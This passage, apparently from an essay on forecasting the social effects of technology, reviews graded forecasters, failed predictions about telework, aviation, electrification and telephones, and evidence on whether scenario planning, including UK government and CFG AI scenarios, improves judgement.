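People have since graded many individual forecasters. The software engineer Dan Luu graded futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, plus a few people he remembered as having done better. Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes discusses the records of three science-fiction writers, most of whose predictions were about events at least 30 years ahead. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports an assessment of *Anticipations*, H. G. Wells's 1901 book about the coming century.

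| Forecaster | Source of the grade | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| H. G. Wells | The Wilson Quarterly | About 80%, at least in part |
| Isaac Asimov, science-fiction writer | Cold Takes | About half |
| Robert Heinlein, science-fiction writer | Cold Takes | About 35% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Luu | 50% |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | Luu | 7% |
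| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | 3% |

These figures aren't comparable. Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were right, and an article repeating this cited a list on Wikipedia, but Luu graded the same list and found only 7 percent right. Much of a gap this large must come from how generously each grader reads a prediction. Scores also depend on how difficult the predictions are. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, but Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions.

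None of these grades separates technical predictions from social ones, but Luu's explanation of the failures is relevant to single-factor thinking. The worst forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject, such as ever-faster computers, unlimited economic growth or environmental collapse. They generally did badly "whether or not their favored big ideas were correct". The better forecasters knew their subjects well and learned from their mistakes. Luu acknowledges that he chose most of these better forecasters from memory, which could easily have biased the comparison.

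Wells is an exception because his successful predictions included social changes as well as inventions. He foresaw motorways, guerrilla warfare and the merging of the cities between Boston and Washington. "At least partly right" is a lenient standard, but his book is evidence that a forecaster can sometimes predict how people will reorganize their lives around a new technology.

### Telework and traffic

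Mokhtarian's *Telecommunications and Travel* traces back to the 1870s the idea that telecommunications would replace some travel. The energy crises of the 1970s revived it, and in the 1980s planners hoped that telework would reduce congestion and air pollution. They reasoned that people who work at home don't drive to the office, so more telework should mean less traffic.

One published forecast held that telework might replace 12 percent of all trips. Mokhtarian (1996), in *The information highway*, recounts how the transport researcher Ilan Salomon tried to find out where the number came from. The forecast cited three sources. One contained no explicit forecast of how many trips telework would replace. Another included important qualifications that the forecast ignored, and it relied on three earlier studies, at least one of which also gave no number. The forecast failed because of careless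 citation, and would have failed even if nothing else in the world had changed.

Better measurements existed by the 1990s. In trials in California and around Seattle, teleworkers travelled 52 to 54 miles on an ordinary weekday and about 13 miles, or 75 percent less, on a day they worked at home. But in 1991 only about 6 percent of California's workforce teleworked, for an average of 1.2 days a week, so about 1.4 percent of workers were teleworking on a typical working day. Because total travel also includes weekends, holidays and people without jobs, Mokhtarian and her colleagues estimated that teleworking saved half a percent of the state's vehicle miles, too little to detect on the roads.

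If four to six times as many people teleworked and everything else stayed the same, the saving would rise to 2 or 3 percent. But Mokhtarian expected that later teleworkers would probably save fewer miles a day, because the early ones lived twice as far from their jobs as other workers did. Mokhtarian also expected other drivers to use any space that opened up on the roads. If 100 teleworkers stop using a crowded road and 60 drivers who had been avoiding it come back, traffic falls by only 40 cars. Similarly, a 1994 report to the British government, described in Lyons (2014), *Transport's digital age transition*, concluded that building new roads could generate some new traffic.

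These responses help to explain why studies of telework produced different results. Mokhtarian reports that every evaluation of telework alone found less travel, while the few studies that covered all of people's communication and travel tended to find that the two grew together. A short study of one programme counts the cancelled commutes but misses indirect effects, such as a family moving further from the office two years later, or business contacts made by email leading to a flight. An evaluator can therefore measure the direct effect correctly and still mislead planners about the total effect. During the 1990s, as email and mobile phones spread, Americans kept driving more per person.

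Telework also spread more slowly than many people had predicted, and people often gave it up. In one study, the median teleworker stopped after nine months. Some managers disliked it, and some workers missed their colleagues or feared being passed over for promotion. The forecasts had overestimated how much firms would change and underestimated how much everybody's travel habits would change. The pandemic of 2020 removed many of the obstacles, and working from home became several times more common, yet by 2023 Americans were again driving about as many miles as in 2019.

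Lyons notes that car use stopped growing in several countries in the early 2000s, perhaps partly because of digital technology, but finds that nobody has established digital technology's net effect on travel. *Assessing future travel demand* describes how the freezer also affected travel by letting families shop weekly instead of daily, which helped large out-of-town supermarkets succeed and made people more dependent on cars. A forecaster who varied only telecommunications would have missed the freezer's effect on traffic.

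Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, an Australian consultancy's guide to past predictions, lists a 1981 forecast by the US General Accounting Office that email would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. Email did become common, but the postal service employed more people in 2000 than in 1981. A growing economy and computerised mailing lists had produced more bills, catalogues and advertisements, and mail volume kept rising until 2006. The forecast was right that email would replace letters, but it seems to have allowed too little for growth in other mail.

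### Why people expected too much

*Failed technology futures* (2000) surveys past expectations of how information technology would affect traffic. It argues that sweeping promises normally come first and sober assessments later, because expectations influence which technologies people develop. Some failed forecasts were therefore partly sales pitches, and the forecasters may have deliberately ignored inconvenient changes. In a companion chapter, *Lessons and pitfalls from failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) add that once a technology is established, people expect it to keep developing along its current path forever.

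Anderson and Stoneman (2009), in *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, draw on Geels and Smit and on a later study to name three major reasons technology forecasts fail. Forecasters exaggerate how far technology determines what happens to society, understand social trends poorly, and assume that change follows a straight line. The first error is close to what critics mean by single-factor thinking. But a straight-line forecast can also fail because the technology itself speeds up or stalls.

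Anderson and Stoneman use the term "snooker ball model" for the mistaken view that people's behaviour stays steady until a technology changes it, in the same way for everyone. They propose instead that people fit a technology into the lives they already lead, and that its makers then alter it to suit what people do. For example, *Assessing future travel demand* cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's finding that American housewives used the time the washing machine saved to keep their homes cleaner, so their total time on housework didn't fall.

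Mulder writes in *Technology & the Future*, a course reader from Delft University of Technology, that early American technology forecasts often predicted the course of an invention without considering society or the economy. The forecasters assumed that technology had social effects but no social causes. Exceptions included a 1944 report by the engineer Theodore von Kármán, which covered both jet aircraft and how the air force should be organised after the war. By the 1960s, critics were pointing to effects several steps removed from the invention. Mulder's example is the contraceptive pill, which made contraception more convenient. This led to greater sexual freedom, then to more venereal disease, and finally to many people going back to condoms.

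### Aircraft and births

In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, which tried to predict how aircraft would change American life for the rest of the century. Caslon Analytics quotes a later account by the sociologist Daniel Bell, who noted that Ogburn covered 21 areas, from religion to crime, and called this a long list of "effects from a single cause". Ogburn began with population and expected aviation to reduce births slightly. He reasoned that because some families had put off having a child to afford a car, others would do the same to afford a private aircraft.

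Americans had about 2.9 million babies in 1945 and 3.8 million in 1947, and the annual number stayed above 4 million from 1954 to 1964. Ogburn's forecast came out at the start of this baby boom, but it could still have been right, because he claimed only that some families would be smaller than they would otherwise have been. If aircraft had reduced births by 1 percent while the end of the war and rising prosperity increased them by a third, he would have been right about aircraft, but a town that planned its schools for a slight fall in births would have had far too few classrooms.

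Ogburn's clearer error was to expect so many families to own aircraft, which remained expensive and difficult to fly. He expected aircraft to have the same consequences as the car, though they lacked the cheap mass production and ease of use that made the car popular. He could have avoided that mistake by studying aviation more carefully, but the baby boom had nothing to do with aviation, and a forecaster could have anticipated it only by studying families.

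### Factories and telephones

Electric motors did far more to factories than replace steam engines. The economic historian Paul David described how a steam engine drove all the machines in a building through long overhead shafts, with a belt running down to each machine. Owners had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. Many early adopters put a large electric motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts, so they saved some fuel but gained little else.

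The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, cheap power from electricity companies, and engineers who knew how to design for the new system. Owners also had little reason to abandon old factories that still made money. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by the early 1920s, when productivity grew rapidly.

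A forecaster in 1900 who assumed that factory design would stay fixed would have expected electric motors to save a modest amount of coal, while one who expected owners to rebuild at once would have predicted the large gains twenty years too soon. David was suggesting why computers had done little for productivity by the late 1980s, not evaluating forecasts, and electrification was only one of several causes of the growth of the 1920s. His case explains how assuming that other conditions stay fixed could mislead a forecaster, but it doesn't establish how often this happened.

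In a well-known failed forecast from 1878, William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, supposedly said that Americans needed the telephone but that Britain had "plenty of messenger boys". He compared a new machine with the cheap labour of the day. He overlooked the possibility that wages would rise, and the fact that telephones, unlike messengers, become more useful as more people use them.

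Alexander Graham Bell did much better in the same year. He told investors that wires would one day connect homes, shops and offices through central exchanges, and that people in different towns would talk to one another. This counts against Anderson and Stoneman's statement that nobody originally conceived of the telephone as a means of communication between people. Their claim that its use developed in ways that contradicted early ideas of "proper use" is better supported. Telephone companies had promoted it for business and practical errands, and for years some discouraged customers from using it to chat. *Taking apart the roads ahead* concludes from the history of information technology that many users can resist the futures that others prescribe for them, and that no such future is therefore inevitable.

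The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected early telephone forecasts in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He thought the best ones tended to come from people who, like Bell, considered the market as well as the technology. Pool also found that the telephone helped both to concentrate cities and to disperse them. It made skyscrapers practical, because thousands of office workers no longer had to send messengers by lift, and it let other businesses move to the suburbs. A forecaster who assumed the telephone would have only one of these effects would have been wrong.

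### When extending one trend works

Kahn and Wiener's success in forecasting computing is the best evidence for simple methods. Albright attributes it to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communications equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Lower costs let more people experiment, their experiments led to new uses, and the new uses paid for further improvements. Someone who trusted these trends could predict the widespread use of computers in business 33 years ahead without any theory of politics or office life.

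But the trend already reflected much of the background. Chips became cheaper because rival companies competed, investors built factories, and customers kept buying. Luu recalls that the industry published a roadmap of expected progress and that manufacturers raced to beat it, so the forecast helped bring about the progress it predicted. Anyone who extended the trend was assuming that all these people would keep adapting as they had before, not that they would stop.

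In Luu's account, Kurzweil extrapolated trends without asking what kept them going. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade the annual gain would exceed a year. The actual increase was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which could not continue indefinitely. Even in computing, Kurzweil expected growth to accelerate while chip engineers widely expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop producing the old gains in speed.

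Forecasts of social trends have also been wrong. *What we got wrong*, a review by the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), quotes a 1983 article about American wives aged 25 to 44. The article warned that, at the pace of the previous two decades, their workforce participation rate would match married men's 97.1 percent within fifteen years. In 1998 the rate for all American women aged 25 to 54 was about 77 percent. Growth had slowed as fewer women remained outside the workforce and those who did had stronger reasons to stay out.

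Some forecasters made the opposite mistake and assumed the technology would change too little. Caslon Analytics reports that in 1981 the consultancy McKinsey predicted fewer than a million American mobile phone users in 2001, and that there were actually about 130 million. Phones had become far smaller and cheaper. Lyons gives a British example from 1992, when two researchers saw no prospect of online grocery shopping because the technology was too limited at the time. By 2010 online grocery sales were worth £4.8 billion a year. That was only about 4 percent of all grocery sales, so a forecast that most people would keep going to the shops would have been right.

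Sometimes the better forecast is that daily life will change little. In the 1990s some writers expected the internet to revive community life, and others expected it to isolate people. Anderson and Stoneman compared time-use diaries kept since the 1970s in four developed countries. The average time spent on work, social activities, reading and television had hardly changed. In a separate British survey, they found no link between internet use and socialising in the first year. Over two years, each extra hour online was associated with about six minutes less socialising. These data end before smartphones became common, and the way people socialised may have changed even if the time they spent on it did not. Still, a forecast that people would divide their time much as before would have been more accurate than either prediction.

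### How much of the failure a fixed background explains

Most of these cases became famous because they failed. There may be several forecasters for each one like Ogburn who also considered a single technology but were right and attracted no attention. Hindsight also makes it easy to name the neglected factor. After the baby boom, anybody can say that Ogburn should have considered demobilised soldiers, but in 1946 there were dozens of other possible changes to consider, most of which never happened. Some quotations in collections of bad predictions are also false. Caslon Analytics itself warns that a US patent official never said that everything had already been invented.

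Bulk grading avoids some of this selection because the grader checks a whole list and counts the successes too. But Albright's experts disagreed about items on Kahn and Wiener's list such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, because almost anything could count. There is also no baseline because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. A score of 45 percent could be poor or impressive, depending on how obvious most of the items were at the time.

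To judge single-factor thinking, researchers would also need forecasts on the same questions from people who let several conditions change. Without those forecasts, they could count every failure caused by changing background conditions and still not know how many a broader method could have prevented. A fair test would include only technologies that arrived. Graders would record the cause of each failed prediction about the technologies' effects, and researchers would then compare forecasters who varied one condition with those who varied several.

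The share of failures caused by assuming a fixed background therefore can't be given as a percentage, but it clearly differs between kinds of forecast. For predictions that a technology will exist by some date, it is probably a minority. Many of these fail because the engineering is too hard or takes too long, as with hibernation. The main exceptions are technologies that governments or the public can stop, such as nuclear excavation. The share is likely to be much larger for predictions of what a technology will do once people have it. Telework and email both arrived, but the expected reductions in travel and post shrank or disappeared as people travelled and posted more for other reasons.

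Even when forecasters missed a background change, they usually made other mistakes too. Telework forecasters relied on bad numbers in the case of the 12 percent of trips, and they overestimated how quickly employers would accept telework. Ogburn had misjudged the market for aircraft even before the baby boom he failed to foresee. The historical record gives AI forecasters good reason to be less confident about social effects than about capabilities, but much weaker grounds for predicting which way they will be wrong. Past forecasters who neglected background changes overestimated the effect of telework on traffic and would have underestimated the effect of electric motors on factories.

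## Scenario planning and the tests of whether it helps

Scenario planning is the best-known attempt to stop people from studying one change and overlooking the rest. Planners describe several possible futures, each with a different combination of changes, and ask how a decision would turn out in each. Companies and governments have used the method for decades, but few researchers have tested whether it helps.

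### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote *The Year 2000*, began writing scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, where he studied nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so he had no past cases to extrapolate from. Instead, he worked out step by step how one might start and how each side might respond.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, made the method popular with businesses. In the early 1970s demand for oil was growing steadily, and many people in the industry expected supply to keep up. Wack's team asked what the exporting countries would want to do. Some would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, which gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground until it was worth more. The team therefore showed Shell's managers scenarios in which supply tightened and prices jumped. Prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

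In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues write that Shell's success brought scenario planning to other companies' attention. By 1981, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. But Shell is famous because its scenarios came close to what happened, and nobody has counted the companies whose scenarios didn't. Phadnis and colleagues also cite a study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but they point out that stronger companies may be more likely to plan this way.

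### Two axes

Planners in many fields now use a two-axis method, which *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes in eight stages. Planners choose a question, list the forces that could affect it, and group these into diagrams of cause and effect. For each group they imagine two extreme but plausible outcomes. They then rank the groups by importance and uncertainty, cross the top two to make a grid of four boxes, add details to each box, and turn each box into a story.

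A labour ministry might sort its scenarios by the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers. One scenario would then combine fast progress with a single developer. The planners still have to decide what else happens in that scenario. They might write that the government takes over the developer, unions strike and robots stay expensive.

The other factors do change in this method, but each takes only one value per box. Six factors with two possible outcomes each make 64 combinations, and the ministry sees only four. It never finds out how fast a single developer would progress if the government left the company alone.

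Planners also tend to assume that a force they consider predictable will turn out the same way in all four stories. An office developer in 2015 could reasonably have treated commuting that way, and all four scenarios would then have missed the spread of home working in 2020.

### How the British scenarios were made

*Morphological analysis* can handle more factors. Planners list the possible values of each factor, combine them in every way, and remove the inconsistent combinations. In 2023, the Government Office for Science used this method and workshops with more than 70 experts to make its first set of AI scenarios.

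The office began with five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries deal with one another. For each, it described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It then tested each outcome against those of the other uncertainties. Five uncertainties make ten pairs, and each pair has four pairings of outcomes, so this required at most 40 judgements. Ruling out one pairing removes eight combinations. The checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

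The four exclusions in this table would be enough to get from 32 to 13, but they are invented, and the office's own may have been quite different.

| Pairing ruled out | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 32 |
| Slow progress with very wide use | Firms wouldn't rely on weak AI | 24 |
| Very wide use with poor safety | People wouldn't trust it | 20 |
| Poor safety with close international cooperation | Cooperating governments would enforce standards | 16 |
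| Close international cooperation with open access to the best AI | Cooperating governments would restrict dangerous systems | 13 |

Each reason sounds sensible, but the one about trust would have ruled out "Take-Off", the most alarming story in the office's 2026 set. In that story, countries hurry to adopt unsafe AI because they are in an arms race. Planners need a theory of how people behave to judge whether two outcomes contradict each other, and if the theory is wrong, they can discard a future they most need to consider.

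The experts' votes also don't measure probability, because the experts chose scenarios for variety. The office treats likelihood as outside the scope of its work, so a reader shouldn't give each of the five scenarios a one-in-five chance.

For the 2026 update, the office kept the method and most of the factors. It made job losses a separate, sixth factor and moved constraints on AI development, such as shortages of computing power, from the ownership factor to the capability factor. It also rewrote the evidence and all five stories, and added one with entirely new themes, "Augmented Growth", to balance the risks with opportunities. Six factors scored from 1 to 5 allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, far too many to discuss in a workshop.

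The Brussels think tank CFG started with even more factors. Its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes how the team listed 25, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. The team then discarded many of these by looking at pairs and triplets of answers. For example, it ruled out an escalating arms race between America and China unless AI could greatly speed up AI research, which alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team grouped the rest into ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts.

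CFG wanted its nine factors to be as causally independent as possible, so that each would add something new. It considered a public backlash, a world recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan to be causes of changes in these factors, and job losses to be an effect, so it left them all out. Most of these are background conditions in the sense used here. CFG could still include them in individual stories, as it did with an invasion of Taiwan in "Hot War", but it did not vary them systematically.

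The team also discarded some combinations that it found plausible. It left out the one in which anyone can download powerful models but large-scale misuse doesn't happen, because misuse mattered more to policymakers. That is reasonable for a set of policy tests, but someone who treated the set as a sample of possible futures would think open models more dangerous than CFG's own judgement implies.

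### How factors push on one another

Morphological analysis treats two outcomes as either compatible or not. *Cross-impact analysis* also accounts for how strongly each outcome raises or lowers the chance of the others. Some versions express this with probabilities, while in *cross-impact balances* experts give scores, often from −3 to +3.

The scores below are invented. A positive score favours the outcome at the top of the column, and a negative one favours its opposite (slow growth, distant rivals or light government control).

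| If this is true | Fast growth in capability | Close rivals | Strict government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is fast | | −1 | +1 |
| Growth is slow | | +1 | −1 |
| Rivals are close | +2 | | −2 |
| Rivals are distant | −1 | | +2 |
| Control is strict | −3 | −2 | |
| Control is light | +2 | +2 | |

Close rivals get +2 for fast growth because competition makes developers hurry. They get −2 for strict control because a government that fears losing a race is reluctant to slow its own companies. Light control helps rivals stay close, since people and methods move freely between companies.

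The planner tests a combination by adding up the scores for each factor. The combination is consistent if each total agrees with the combination's outcome for that factor.

| Growth, rivals, control | Total for fast growth | Total for close rivals | Total for strict control | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, close, light | +4 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| Fast, close, strict | −1 | −3 | −1 | No |
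| Fast, distant, light | +1 | +1 | +3 | No |
| Fast, distant, strict | −4 | −3 | +3 | No |
| Slow, close, light | +4 | +3 | −3 | No |
| Slow, close, strict | −1 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Slow, distant, light | +1 | +3 | +1 | No |
| Slow, distant, strict | −4 | −1 | +1 | Yes |

Only two of the eight combinations are consistent. One is a race under light control, and the other is slow growth with distant rivals under strict control. Fast growth with distant rivals and light control, which resembles a single-factor scenario, is inconsistent in two ways. Rivals would catch up (−1 + 2 = +1), and the government would tighten control (+1 + 2 = +3).

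A defender of the single-factor scenario could change the scores. If the leader's method is a secret that rivals can't copy even under light control, that +2 becomes 0 and the total for close rivals falls to −1. If the government also fails to notice what is happening, neither fast growth nor a large lead makes it stricter, and the total for strict control is 0. With both changes, the single-factor scenario is consistent. The matrix doesn't show whether secrecy and inattention are realistic, but a writer who uses it has to state them as assumptions.

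Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied this method to the IPCC's widely used emissions scenarios of 2000. Those scenarios rested on four storylines about population, economic growth, energy and politics. Schweizer and Kriegler found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency. After generating and ranking a very large number of other combinations, they also found that the IPCC's set underrepresented futures with carbon-intensive development. The IPCC's writers had varied several factors together by judgement, but missed a combination that a systematic search could find.

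The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of interacting global crises that has 11 factors, with 45 possible states in total. These make 4.05 million possible worlds in 2040, only a very small number of which are stable enough to last.

For AI, that emphasis on stability is a drawback. An inconsistent combination is under pressure to change, but the method doesn't normally show how long the change would take. In the invented example, the leader might face light control and distant rivals for a year before either changed. If a takeoff lasts six months, the most dangerous part of the scenario could happen under a combination that the matrix excludes.

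### Wider imagination

Advocates of scenario planning tend to promise that it can help planners imagine a wider range of outcomes, make better decisions, and give more accurate probabilities. One of these can improve without the others.

In a 1993 paper, Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, tested whether using scenarios changes the range of outcomes people imagine. He asked MBA students to forecast quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's market share, and to give a range they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. But Schoemaker had no control group, and some of the widening might have come from thinking about the question again.

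Scenarios that are too strange can have the opposite effect. In *Scenario Planning*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, Schoemaker notes that people's ranges may shrink when they have to give reasons for extreme outcomes. They find their own reasons hard to believe and become surer that nothing extreme will happen.

*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) did use a control group. Psychology undergraduates made long-range forecasts on topics such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that this result could conflict with Schoemaker's because of the control group or because of the tasks, since his students knew more about what they were forecasting.

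A newer experiment tested the instructions that planners give. Derbyshire and colleagues recruited 264 people with degrees through an online platform and showed them diagrams of the causes of British house prices and COVID-19 deaths. Everyone saw the latest figure and gave a high and a low value for a date several months ahead. The researchers asked some people for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. Some people saw simple diagrams, while others saw diagrams with more causes and links between them.

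| Average gap between high and low house prices | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| "Plausible" | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| "Surprising" | £174,000 | £213,000 |

Asking for surprising prices roughly doubled the range. Asking for "plausible" prices, the word used in the standard two-axis method, gave a range little wider than asking for "probable" ones. The COVID-19 results are weaker evidence. Surprising values again had the widest range on average, but a few enormous answers from people with simple diagrams seem to explain most of that. Among people with complex diagrams, the range averaged about 10,100 deaths for surprising values and about 10,700 for plausible ones.

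The diagrams are more relevant to the complaint about single-factor thinking. Derbyshire and colleagues expected people who saw more interacting causes to give wider ranges, but found no significant effect for either subject. Showing people more factors may therefore stretch their imagination less than directly asking them to imagine surprises.

Wider ranges aren't always more useful either. The latest average price participants saw was £264,244, for August 2021. A year later the official average was about £296,000, which was within even the typical "probable" range. A wider range could still be worth having, because the pandemic had already produced several outcomes that a range like the "probable" one would have missed, but the experiment didn't measure the ranges' accuracy.

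Scenario workshops can also steer people's imagination. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates saw real but one-sided views of the business world before developing scenarios. These views could dramatically change the scenarios they developed. An AI workshop that opens with a film about a rogue superintelligence will probably produce different scenarios from one that opens with a talk about disappointing sales.

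### Better decisions

*Framing bias* is the tendency to judge the same choice differently depending on how it is worded. For example, a plan that saves 80 of a factory's 200 jobs sounds better than the same plan described as losing 120. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But as Phadnis and colleagues note, the students rated their own decisions, so this improvement may partly reflect how much they liked the method.

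Phadnis and colleagues ran the most realistic tests, with real experts and real investments. They held day-long workshops at a state transport department, an American seaport and a federal transport agency, all of which were planning for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners. A few days before the workshop, each expert judged a list of possible investments, such as roads and rail lines. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. The experts discussed their own scenario in the morning and heard about the others in the afternoon.

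By the end of the day, experts at the transport department had changed 55 percent of their judgements, either about whether to make an investment or about how sure they were. At the port, they had changed 69 percent. Average confidence at the port hardly moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent, because confidence rose for about as many judgements as it fell. People who were certain at the start changed least. At the port, 37 percent of their judgements changed after the morning session, compared with 76 percent of the rest.

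Experts tended to move towards investments that suited their scenario. At the port, 63 percent of the changed judgements about investments that the group had found useful in its scenario became more favourable. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable. This pattern is partly circular, because the same experts' votes decided which investments counted as useful.

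Even if the scenarios caused the whole shift, it isn't clearly an improvement. The researchers assigned each expert a scenario at random, so an expert who came to favour a rail line after the morning session might have turned against it if given a different scenario. Hearing about the other scenarios in the afternoon should have corrected some of this. But many people encounter only one AI scenario, so the effect of the morning session is the relevant one for them.

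At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing, from building specific projects to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure and deciding later. The least flexible option received 65 percent of their choices before the workshop and 50 percent afterwards, while the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20 to 34 percent. Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, so this is the best evidence that scenarios improve decisions, but it is indirect. There was no control group, the experts didn't face the consequences of their choices, and it will take decades to learn whether keeping options open was worth the delay.

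### More accurate probabilities

The evidence about accuracy is mostly unfavourable. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because relations could also be suspended for other reasons. Both groups gave low probabilities, but the second group's were around three times as high.

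The invasion of Poland made the break in diplomatic relations easier to imagine by supplying a cause. Scenario writers supply causes on purpose, because a story in which one event leads to another is easier to follow and remember. A scenario that explains how rivals, governments and voters respond to AI may therefore seem more probable than a bare claim about AI, although each added response makes it less probable.

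Philip Tetlock studied what happens when people imagine many stories instead of one. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is best known for the finding that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), pointed out "a fascinating exception" near the end of the book. Tetlock had asked people to judge how likely various futures were for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan, before and after exercises like those that scenario consultants sell. Afterwards they gave too much probability to too many outcomes, and their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the foxes, whose forecasts got worse.

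Suppose, for example, that a woman thinks Canada has a 70 percent chance of staying together and a 30 percent chance of breaking up. She then imagines four ways it could break up, finds each quite believable, and gives each 15 percent. The break-up now has a 60 percent chance, and her total is 130 percent. If she scales everything down to add up to 100, the chance of a break-up is still 46 percent. She has learned nothing new about Canada, but her estimate has risen by about half because she divided one outcome into several vivid ones.

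This is a serious problem for people who hope to correct single-factor thinking by imagining more changes. Someone who pictures a war over Taiwan, a stock market crash, a workers' revolt and a new law may go from ignoring them all to overestimating the probability of each. The remedy is to set the total probability first and then divide it, but workshops that avoid probabilities don't do this.

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students in Turkey graphs of made-up weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. Demand varied randomly around an average of 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast and the researchers could measure accuracy exactly. One group saw only the graphs. Two others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly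 for one group and strongly for the other.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from their production plans (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The students who read scenarios made errors about 40 percent larger, and their production plans were also worse. The best possible plan would have sold 696 units. All three groups greatly underestimated how much demand could vary, and reading scenarios didn't correct this. Yet the students who received the scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

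Goodwin and colleagues found that scenarios worsened forecasts by making students react more strongly to the last point on the graph. For the steadier products, if that point was 10 units above the product's average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units, and those with scenarios by about 15. The students with scenarios seem to have accepted whichever story matched the latest movement and ignored the other. Similarly, a reader who has just seen an impressive new AI model may remember only the fast scenario in a set. But the test put scenarios at a disadvantage, because the stories contained no real information about demand. A scenario that included news of a rival's new factory, for example, might have helped the forecasters.

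Other studies also found that balancing one story with its opposite doesn't reliably help. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made forecasters more confident but no more accurate. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people estimated what would happen to product demand or a stock index if a given scenario came true. Also seeing the opposite scenario made their estimates more extreme, though it should have made no difference because each estimate assumed that the given scenario had come true.

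### From workshops to AI

None of these experiments was about AI, and most of them studied students or members of the public. The transport experts in Phadnis and colleagues' study are the closest match to officials planning for AI. But port planners choose from a known list of projects and have 30 years to see how trade develops. Flexibility is worth less if an AI takeoff lasts months, because a government that keeps its options open may have no time to use them.

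AI scenarios also go out of date quickly. The British government published its first set in April 2025, after about two years of work, and replaced it in June 2026. CFG added an ending to one of its scenarios during drafting because Chinese developers had released competitive models. A scenario about ports can stay useful for decades, but planners may have to rebuild AI scenarios every year or two. Phadnis and colleagues acknowledge that their one-day tests can't show the effects of repeated use.

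How people encounter a scenario may also matter. Goodwin and colleagues note that people who write their own scenarios sometimes become less overconfident, but the students they tested, like Kuhn and Sniezek's, read scenarios written by someone else. Most people who know *AI 2027* have also read it as a finished story. The officials and researchers who played through versions of it in tabletop exercises had to respond to one another's moves and may have gained more, but no experiment has compared them with readers.

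The results therefore favour using AI scenarios to find neglected possibilities and test plans, and using other methods to estimate probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining scenarios with forecasts. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a bare probability, such as a 20 percent chance of some event, whether anything they do would change it. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how soon AI would reach a given level under different investment plans or diplomatic agreements. Scenario planners would supply the conditions, and forecasters would estimate what follows from each.

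## Forecasting tournaments on questions with several factors

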